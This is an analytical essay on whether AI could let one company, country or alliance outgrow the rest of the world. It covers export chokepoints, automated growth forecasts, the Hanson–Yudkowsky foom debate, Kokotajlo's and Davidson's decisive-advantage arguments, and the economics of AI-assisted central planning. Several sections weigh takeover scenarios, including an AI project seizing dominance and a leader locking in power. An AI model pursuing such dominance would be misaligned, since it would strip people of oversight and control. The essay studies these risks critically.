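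Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Both sides paused some tariffs, and China suspended its newer mineral controls and promised to resume buying American soybeans. In November 2026, they extended the truce to 10 January 2027. China kept 24 percentage points of its tariff on American goods suspended and continued to charge 10%. The United States kept 178 exemptions from its tariffs and suspended its action against Chinese shipping.

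China therefore gained tariff relief but kept the means to apply pressure again. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser as saying that exporters still need licences and that sales to the American military remain forbidden. Mineral shipments to the United States resumed, though American officials complained in November 2026 that China had not fully kept its promises.

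But China did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls. One week after China announced the extension, the US Commerce Department published a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent AI chips in other countries. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is right, the earlier controls had a large gap, and China's own chip industry was still far from meeting the country's needs.

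Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. This would let American officials see who is using AI chips around the world, adding Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect to a chokepoint. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends largely on how strictly they apply it.

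Cutting off a rival's magnets does damage sooner than cutting off its chips. A motor factory stops when it runs out of magnets, perhaps within weeks. Chips already delivered keep working for years, so chip controls slow a rival's growth more than they disrupt its current work. This difference in speed probably helped China get a truce quickly. In the longer run the chip controls may matter more, because a shortage of computing power this year also holds back a country's next generation of AI.

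So far, neither country has been able to dictate to the other, as one would expect in a decentralised order. But this balance depends on each continuing to need what the other sells.

### The arithmetic of the missing few per cent

A group's closure measures how near it is to escaping this dependence. Suppose that a system with closure *c* needs inputs worth *Y* a year to produce at level *Y*, and so makes *cY* of them itself. It has to import the rest, which is (1 − *c*)*Y*. If outsiders will sell it only *M* a year, then

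Y ≤ M / (1 − c)

At 50% closure, the system can produce at most 2*M*. The limit rises to 20*M* at 95% and 100*M* at 99%, and at 100% imports set no limit at all. Halving the share that must still be imported doubles the limit, so going from 98% to 99% closure doubles it, while going from 50% to 60% raises it by only a quarter, to 2.5*M*. The last few per cent therefore matter more than all the progress before them.

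The formula overstates output when one import cannot replace another. Suppose an economy is 95% closed and needs 4 cents of foreign chips and 1 cent of foreign magnets for every dollar of output. Outsiders will sell it $4 billion of chips a year but only $0.5 billion of magnets. By the formula, imports of $4.5 billion would support output of $90 billion. But the magnets are only enough for $50 billion, and the extra chips are useless. With many imports, the one that is scarcest relative to need limits output. A shortage of a gas worth 0.06% of chip sales can therefore limit chip production.

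Under a complete embargo, *M* is zero, and output falls to zero once stocks run out. But a system with very high closure could live on its stocks for a long time. If it is 99.9% closed and has stored imports worth a tenth of a year's output, it can keep its output constant for 100 years, provided nothing spoils. If its output instead doubles every year, the same stockpile runs out in the seventh year. An embargo is therefore much more effective against a group that is trying to outgrow the world than against one that only wants to survive.

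A group can raise its closure by learning to make what it lacks or by redesigning its products to do without it. Advanced AI could help with both. It might find a motor design that needs no rare earths, or make an older type of chip good enough for the job. Today's supply chain reflects the cheapest way to make today's products, but a group under embargo would accept worse products.

### Could AI and robots close the gap?

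Some writers think AI will eventually run an industrial economy that needs no human workers and can build more of every machine it contains. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect such an economy to grow faster and faster, because robots can build more robots and experience makes each one cheaper. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three phases: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots that can build and maintain more robots take over, and finally factories assemble products by placing individual atoms.

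*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast the second phase could go with present manufacturing methods. It combines the US government's record of what each of 398 industries buys from the others with figures for how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. It then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if nobody consumed anything. The simplest version of the calculation has only one kind of machine. If a machine worth $1 produces 60 cents' worth of new machines a year, after replacing worn parts, the stock doubles in a little over a year.

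With free labour and every plant running day and night, the estimated doubling time is about ten months. Including the cost of robots and computers lengthens this only slightly, because a robot costing $30,000 could do work worth $260,000 a year. Allowing for poorer mineral deposits, a move away from fossil fuels and construction delays raises it to 14 months. If people consume part of the output at a rate economists consider reasonable, it rises to about 26 months. These estimates assume no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but it relies on the same government tables, so it adds little independent support.

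The calculation estimates how fast an economy could grow if it had no foreign trade from the start. It doesn't show whether a group that wants to break away could do without that trade in the first place. It also uses averages for whole industries. One dollar of "electronics" in the tables may include work by a machine that only ASML can build, and the averages don't show how long it would take someone else to build one.

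The analysis also expects the transition from today's economy to take several years, since machinery makes up 17% of output in the fastest-growing version, compared with about 1% in the United States now. If outsiders held their sales at the present level during those years, an economy that raised its closure from 95% to 99.5% could grow tenfold, or a little over three doublings. At 14 months per doubling, it would reach that limit in about four years and then stop growing unless it had learned to make the last half per cent.

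There are also not yet many robots to start with. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories built roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, output would reach 100 million a year in a little over six years. Such a trend can easily break, but the estimate assumes ordinary human managers and workers. Epoch AI expects robots that build robots to matter only after many capable ones are already at work.

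Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of accelerating growth depends on learning. They think the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must eventually stop the acceleration.

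One reader who replied to them argued that energy would be that limit. Suppose a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the panels' power went into making more panels, the stock would take at least about eight months to double. For it to double every week, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss, a panel would have to generate that energy in about ten days. Another reader thought that Davidson and Hadshar were too cautious, since a superintelligent system might learn more from each robot it built than human engineers do. Both could be right, because better designs can reduce the energy needed to make a panel but cannot increase the sunlight that reaches it.

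Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes a more compact route to self-sufficiency, in which manufacturing plants become steadily more general, as computers did when they displaced single-task devices. A more general plant needs fewer kinds of input, so a group cut off from trade would lack fewer of them. General plants displace specialised ones only if the savings from mass-producing one type of plant and not having to retool it exceed what a specialised plant saves in time and energy. In the last scenario, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

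Hanson accepts that the first group to own such a plant could gain a large and sudden cost advantage, in business or in war. The size of the advantage depends on how expensive production was just before. The first fully self-sufficient plant might be only a little better than its rivals if nearly self-sufficient ones were already common, but the gap could be enormous if nothing like it existed. How suddenly the advantage arrives depends on how fast the plant copies itself, how far behind competitors are, and whether it has designs ready to make. This concession is consistent with his doubts about autarky, because he considers the self-copying plant the least likely of his five scenarios.

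Given the growth estimates, I think a fully automated economy could plausibly expand very quickly once it existed. I also think, based on the embargo calculations, that suppliers could probably slow its development before then.

### Who would be seeking closure?

A company, a country and an alliance would start from very different positions. An AI company makes almost none of its physical inputs. Even if it bought robots and built its own factories, the factories would be on some country's land and probably on its power grid. That country's government could cut the power or seize the factories long before the company reached 99% closure.

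Even a large country with its own mines, power stations, army and laws may have only a small share of the chip industry. According to Varas and colleagues, firms and plants in the United States accounted for 38% of the value added in the worldwide chip industry in 2019, and those in China for 9%. If the American share is a rough measure of closure in chips, the United States could produce at most about 1.6 times the value of its imports. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe together accounted for 87%, which raises the limit to nearly eight times. The real limit could be much lower in both cases, because China refines most of the rare earths.

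An alliance can therefore get much closer to self-sufficiency than any of its members, but it is not a single agency, because each member that owns a chokepoint can refuse to go along with the others. The United States has some hold over ASML, because 27% of the suppliers for its EUV machines are in North America, but those suppliers can't build the machine without the Dutch and German ones. If the Dutch government decided that its allies were using AI to rule the world, it could forbid ASML to ship them any more machines, and they would have no other seller.

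## Could one group outgrow all the others?

Suppliers can refuse to serve a group that tries to break away from the world economy, but a group might come to dominate while still trading. If its output or research grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, its rivals would become too small to resist it. The chance of this depends on how a group's size affects its growth and how quickly others can copy what the leader learns.

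### The 2008 debate

Much of the disagreement goes back to blog posts from late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another, keeps every improvement secret, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team much better at improving them, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands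 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart controlled too little of what his progress depended on. Better software did not give him better chips or cheaper electricity, because other companies made those. In his post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky argued that a group becomes more likely to outgrow the others as it produces more of these inputs itself.

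Yudkowsky imagined a future in which computers can run copies of human researchers' minds. One team gets its copies working a day before its rivals, at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour the copies do more than a year's work, which they use to make themselves ten times faster. In the next hour they do eleven years' work. The rivals are still only a day behind, but at this speed the copies can do more than 270 years of research in a day. Yudkowsky wanted to show that races become less stable as research and production speed themselves up, though he didn't believe the future would look like this.

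He was less worried about factories that build things atom by atom. Many countries would probably have factories that made 90% or 99% of their own parts before any country had one that made all of them. The owner of such a factory would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing.

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson replied that people can see any important new technology as a fight to the finish. Once a powerful group sees it that way, the group stops sharing and others may have to do the same, which makes the belief come true. He thought governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

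Hanson's economic argument was that innovations spread to competitors. When our form of life first appeared, it seems to have wiped out every other. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, which Hanson attributed mainly to information spreading more easily. He conceded that one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough needed to copy minds when computers were already far cheaper than human wages. He found the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario hardest to believe. As he understood it, an AI would probably go from much less capable than people to much more capable in under a week, before any rival team could respond.

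Yudkowsky accepted that the answer depends on the technology. With some technologies, no group would take everything even if they all kept secrets. With others, probably including atom-by-atom manufacturing, a leader could pull away by keeping secrets, but sharing would prevent this. He thought that with AI, one project might be able to take over even after years of sharing, because progress would depend more on large insights and AI projects had too little in common to use each other's improvements.

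Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson wrote down a test, but their reasons suggest what should change their minds. If AI companies quickly copied each other's methods and progress came from many small gains, AI would look less special than Yudkowsky thought. Hanson would be wrong if one team's AI sped up its own research so much that the team drew far ahead before anyone could copy it.

### How a small lead grows

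If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. A country eight times the size of another stays eight times its size, even if both double every month.

A large difference in growth rates quickly changes shares of world output. Suppose a bloc has 20% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. The bloc starts at a quarter of the size of the rest, and that ratio rises by about 26% a year (1.30 divided by 1.03). The bloc reaches half of world output in about 6 years and 90% in about 15. But reaching 90% requires that nobody else adopts the bloc's methods for 15 years.

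A lead can also widen when everyone follows the same rule, if growth speeds up with size. Suppose that

dY/dt = 0.1 × Y²

where *Y* is output and *t* is time in years. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of 0.1 × *Y*, so an economy of size 1 grows at 10% a year and an economy of size 2 at 20%. Two economies start at 1 and 0.9, and neither trades with the other nor copies it.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
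|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.11 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.26 | 12.1 |

The leader starts out slightly larger, so it grows slightly faster, and its growth rate rises further as it gets larger. More generally, if dY/dt = kY^p, the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller one rises when *p* is above 1, stays constant when *p* is 1 and falls when *p* is below 1.

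The leader stays 1.1 years ahead throughout. The smaller economy takes that long to grow from 0.9 to 1, the leader's starting size, and then follows the same path. The leader reaches 100 after 9.9 years and the follower after 11. As with self-copying robots, a physical limit would have to stop this growth, in this case within ten years. If output could not rise above 100, the leader would be more than ten times the follower's size for only about 12 weeks, and the follower would catch up about 13 months after the leader stopped growing. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

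Accelerating growth also magnifies differences other than size. Suppose the smaller economy invests more, and so grows a quarter faster than the leader would at the same size. Its growth rate starts at 11.25%, compared with the leader's 10%. It overtakes the leader after about four and a half years, then pulls away.

### Could one country do it?

Davidson applies this kind of equation to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes the kind of fully automated economy that he and Hadshar described, in which growth speeds up over time. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He leaves out any military response by other countries, to see whether one country could outgrow the rest through economic growth alone.

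In the simplest version, countries don't trade, and the largest one eventually produces almost everything. With trade, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it went alone, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. In the numerical example, the leader faces two followers, each of size 0.9, that pool their economies. Their combined economy of 1.8 starts growing at 18% a year. After five years they have 18 and the leader has 2. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries united.

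Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output if it led in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the share to 73%, close to his figure. China might pass half instead, especially if superintelligence needed a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

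Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. But the losses could easily be uneven. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost half, the two sides would produce the same amount. He considers gradual separation more plausible, because the leader could keep growing while it replaced its foreign suppliers.

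Members of a bloc would also have to worry about being excluded next. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. Any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the remaining 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop parts of its own country from breaking away. An alliance of separate governments would still not be a singleton, even if it held together.

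He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends existing controls on AI chips and leaves authoritarian countries behind.

The leader could then make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country took 90% of the solar system's resources while it produced 90% of world output, rivals that later caught up in technology would still have far fewer resources.

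### How long a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single AI project could gain such an advantage even without a sudden jump in capability. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo believes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If change came 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be as decisive as a 30-year lead.

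He thought a company could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. It could use every public idea as well as its own, so it would know more than any single rival even if the rest of the world discovered more in total. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to take over the world this way if it chose to.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The company is three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, so the same 90 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900 secret ideas.

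He compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that starts three seconds behind stays three seconds behind, just as the follower in the growth example stays 1.1 years behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the time between the cars shrinks. If a company makes only a small part of the world's progress, the time by which it leads would therefore tend to shrink as general progress sped up.

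Kokotajlo gave up the original argument but still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not think this was plausible for a company.

### How followers catch up

A follower can buy the leader's products, copy them, steal its secrets or invest more heavily. Davidson gives examples of copying in the Forethought article. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on training methods from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, and rivals can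 take apart any robot or phone they get hold of.

AI companies also have strong reasons to sell abroad. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems tell workers in a German factory how to build robots. The robots are then in Germany, where they can build more robots. If several American companies compete for the work, the German firm may keep most of the profit.

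Secrets could become easier to keep if AI systems replaced most human researchers, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing. Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, though he is unsure whether this would be enough to preserve a lead.

A fixed delay in copying gives the leader a bigger advantage as growth speeds up. If followers copy everything six months late and output grows by 3% a year, the leader is about 1.5% ahead. If output doubles every month, the same delay means the leader produces 64 times as much as its followers. Followers can stay close only if they also learn to copy faster.

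### How long leads last now

So far, other developers have matched the best AI models within weeks or months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. Since then the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks. Some of these changes may be a company overtaking its own earlier model, because the count is of models and not companies.

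Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These short leads support Hanson's claim that innovations leak, but the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company could have a better one in private. The data also come from a period when people still directed most AI research, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over that work. A four-month lead would already be long enough in the fastest version of Kokotajlo's scenario, if it didn't shrink as progress sped up.

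### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies report that their models do much of their programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from people writing code by hand in 2021 to AI agents writing and editing whole files. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and the amount of code per person has risen eightfold. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

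OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI agents. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff had the model several weeks before the public did.

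These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but more code need not mean more discoveries. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an outside test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It gave six AI models an already highly tuned version of the program and let them spend up to $10,000. People had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

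In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong AI's effect on research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. They assume that efficiency and research effort, including staff and experimental computing, both tripled each year. Further gains are harder to find, so keeping up this pace seems to have required tripling effort each time efficiency tripled.

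Tripling efficiency also raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 7 points. If those 7 points made research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point, the next tripling would come as quickly as the last one even if nobody added staff or chips. AI progress would accelerate by itself if the productivity gain per point were larger than this, and would slow down if it were smaller unless people kept adding resources. This is the same condition as in the growth equation, where a lead widens only if *p* is above 1.

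Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an increase of more than ninefold. The engineers' answers are also very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

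But the threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. The paper lists estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for frontier models. With the other numbers unchanged, growth of 2.5-fold a year would raise the threshold to about 18% per point. Tenfold growth would lower it to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would then be high enough for progress to accelerate by itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

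The effect of AI on research also seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. But a self-sustaining acceleration could soon run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Better algorithms may also need more computing power for training before they are useful, in which case an automated laboratory would still have to wait for more chips.

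### From better models to more output

The company with the best AI model does not necessarily have the largest economy behind it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and only slowly at messier work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

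A lead in models can still bring other advantages, because better models attract revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to help train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues think that if AI progress started to sustain itself, small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power between companies or countries. But greater output doesn't automatically give a group power over others, since a much poorer rival may have nuclear weapons.

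Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. In the Forethought article, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research and buying up most of the world's AI chips. It then has to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else owns before a competitor catches up in AI. He estimates the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled its stock every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

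Davidson estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double, though he later added that AI that had already greatly improved itself might do it faster. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. It would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout, and no model has held the top score for much longer than a year.

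## Does AI make central planning workable?

A group that outgrew everyone else would still have to decide what its factories should make. It could leave most of those decisions to markets, since a singleton can allow trade under its rule. But rulers who replaced markets with plans have usually made their economies less productive, which has helped their rivals. If a planned economy grew by 3% a year and a market economy of the same size grew by 5%, the market economy would be twice as large after 36 years. If AI closed that gap, planning would no longer cause a centralised power to fall behind, and its ruler would have less need of independent business owners.

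### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned every mine and factory could not tell which uses of them were wasteful. Suppose the state can build a bridge from either 1,000 tonnes of steel or 6,000 tonnes of concrete. Engineers can confirm that both designs would stand, but which is cheaper depends on what else the country could do with the materials. A private builder can compare their market prices. If the state owns everything used in production, nobody trades these goods, so Mises thought they could have no meaningful prices.

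In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. If the board priced steel at $500 a tonne, and factories ordered 120 tonnes while mills offered 100, it would raise the price until orders matched supply. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises Lange's position as accepting that planners need prices that reflect scarcity, but holding that the board could find these by trial and error.

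In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that both sides of the debate over central planning focused on the easier part of the problem. If a planning board knew all the relevant facts, the best plan would follow by logic. But those facts are scattered among millions of people, one of whom might know of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and another of a ship about to sail half empty. Official statistics lose such details by lumping together goods that differ in quality and location. The details also keep changing, and Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because of change. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

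That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided this information. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. Most never learn about the mine, and they would do the same if the price had risen because someone found a new use for tin.

Hayek admitted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as a market. But even that mind would have to assign a value to each scarce resource and consult those values, because it could not rework the whole plan after every small change. So a superintelligent planner would probably still use something like prices, though it might calculate them itself.

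### Gathering, processing and incentives

A planner has to gather the facts, process them, and give people reasons to reveal what they know and to find out more. Faster computers help most with processing. The economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. In 1962, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to plan the Soviet economy, and the CIA was worried enough to set up a taskforce.

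The Soviet leadership resisted Glushkov's idea, and planners never had nearly enough computing power. Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?* repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a fully detailed plan for the next year. A leading Soviet computer of the late 1960s did about a million operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers now do a trillion times as many. Since 30,000 years is about a trillion seconds, a calculation that took the Soviet computer that long would take one of today's fastest supercomputers about one second.

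More computing power does not fix a central plan based on wrong inputs. A Soviet factory manager who admitted that his plant could make 20% more might get a higher target next year and no reward, so he had good reason not to tell the planners.

Much of the recent argument is about whether AI can gather knowledge that people could never write down. A model trained on recordings of expert salespeople might learn what makes them good, even if they can't explain it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this would remove one of the main reasons for leaving decisions to the people who hold such knowledge.

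### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and two local managers. In one of their examples, the headquarters runs a café franchise and each manager runs a café. They compare central ownership, where the headquarters owns both cafés, with decentralised ownership, where each manager owns one.

The parties first agree who will own what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know a neighbourhood's tastes, and then they produce and share the proceeds. They all work too little, because each bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only part of the return. The better form of ownership is the one that makes them work harder.

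The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, determines the shares. If the parties entered a room one at a time in random order, each party's share would be the average, over all possible orders, of what it adds on entering. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters, so a manager who enters before headquarters can add only what she could produce alone. She enters before headquarters half the time, finds only headquarters one time in six, and finds both headquarters and the other manager one time in three.

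Two numbers then determine the result:

- The coordination multiplier, *λ*, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. If *λ* is 1.5, joint direction makes it worth 50% more.
- Local autonomy, *α*, is the share of her effort's value that a manager who owns her café could keep without headquarters. If *α* is 0.2, she could keep a fifth of it.

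Suppose that an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If she owns the café, the one-in-six chance of that pairing is worth $10 to her. If *α* is 0.2, the hour adds only $12 when she works alone, and the half chance of that is worth another $6. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets nothing from working alone, but the pairing is worth *λ* × $10. When *λ* is 1.6, she has the same incentive under either arrangement, because both totals are $16 before counting the case in which everyone is present, which affects them equally.

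Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. This gives Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1, which is that central ownership produces a larger surplus if

λ > 1 + 3α

Proposition 2 adds Hayek's local knowledge. Each café is now useless without an information asset, *a_I(i)*, which only manager *i* can own. So if headquarters is working with just one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, and *λ* drops out of the comparison. In the example, a manager who owns her café still gets $16 for the extra hour, while one who doesn't gets $10. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases, so the surplus is larger when managers own the cafés, provided nobody can transfer *a_I(i)*.

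AI changes this result if it can turn local knowledge into data or model weights that headquarters can own. The café and the knowledge can then be transferred together, and Proposition 1 applies again. When *α* is 0.2, Proposition 2 favours the managers however large *λ* is, but once the knowledge can be transferred, any *λ* above 1.6 favours headquarters.

Proposition 3 extends the model to *N* similar managers and limits how much headquarters can process. It can coordinate only *K̄* cafés at a time, and the others get none of the gain. Central ownership is then better if

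λ > (N / K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table shows how large *λ* has to be to satisfy this condition.

| Managers (*N*) | Cafés headquarters can process (*K̄*) | Local autonomy (*α*) | *λ* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

If AI lets headquarters process all 100 cafés instead of 20, coordination has to make a manager's effort only about 20% more valuable, rather than six times as valuable. But if the number of things to coordinate grows as fast as processing capacity, the threshold does not change (last row).

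The conditions in Propositions 1 and 3 are sufficient but not necessary. If *λ* is 1.3 in the case with two managers, Proposition 1 does not apply, but central ownership could still be better if the headquarters' effort mattered much more than the managers'.

### What the model assumes

In the model, everyone ends up cooperating regardless of who owns the cafés, so the same effort always produces the same output. Ownership affects only how hard people work. This captures part of Hayek's argument, since people learn more about their surroundings when they benefit from doing so. The model leaves out his concern that a distant office may use local knowledge badly even when everyone is trying hard.

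The model also assumes that managers hand over their knowledge if the parties have agreed that headquarters will own it. In practice, a manager might withhold her most valuable knowledge, especially if she suspected that headquarters would use it to replace her.

The terms in Proposition 3 that decide between the two forms of ownership give the coordination gain only to cafés that headquarters owns. Goldfarb offers online platforms such as Shopify as a counterexample. They provide millions of small sellers with payments, logistics and sales analysis, but the sellers still own their businesses and decide what to sell. If independent shop owners can get most of the coordination gain by subscribing to a service, they have little reason to sell their shops to a chain.

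Goldfarb also points out that a franchise's hardest-to-copy knowledge is often headquarters' understanding of marketing and supply chains, while local managers follow a manual. AI could give that knowledge to a café owner, who might then leave the chain. In the model, this would raise *α*. With two managers, raising *α* from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the threshold from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect coordination to still favour headquarters where local units depend heavily on each other.

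### Evidence from shops

One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples is Mrs. Fields, an American chain of biscuit shops. In the 1980s, its headquarters used an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said a manager's job was to "execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that automatically produced replenishment orders for each store. Central managers, rather than local ones, decided what each store would stock.

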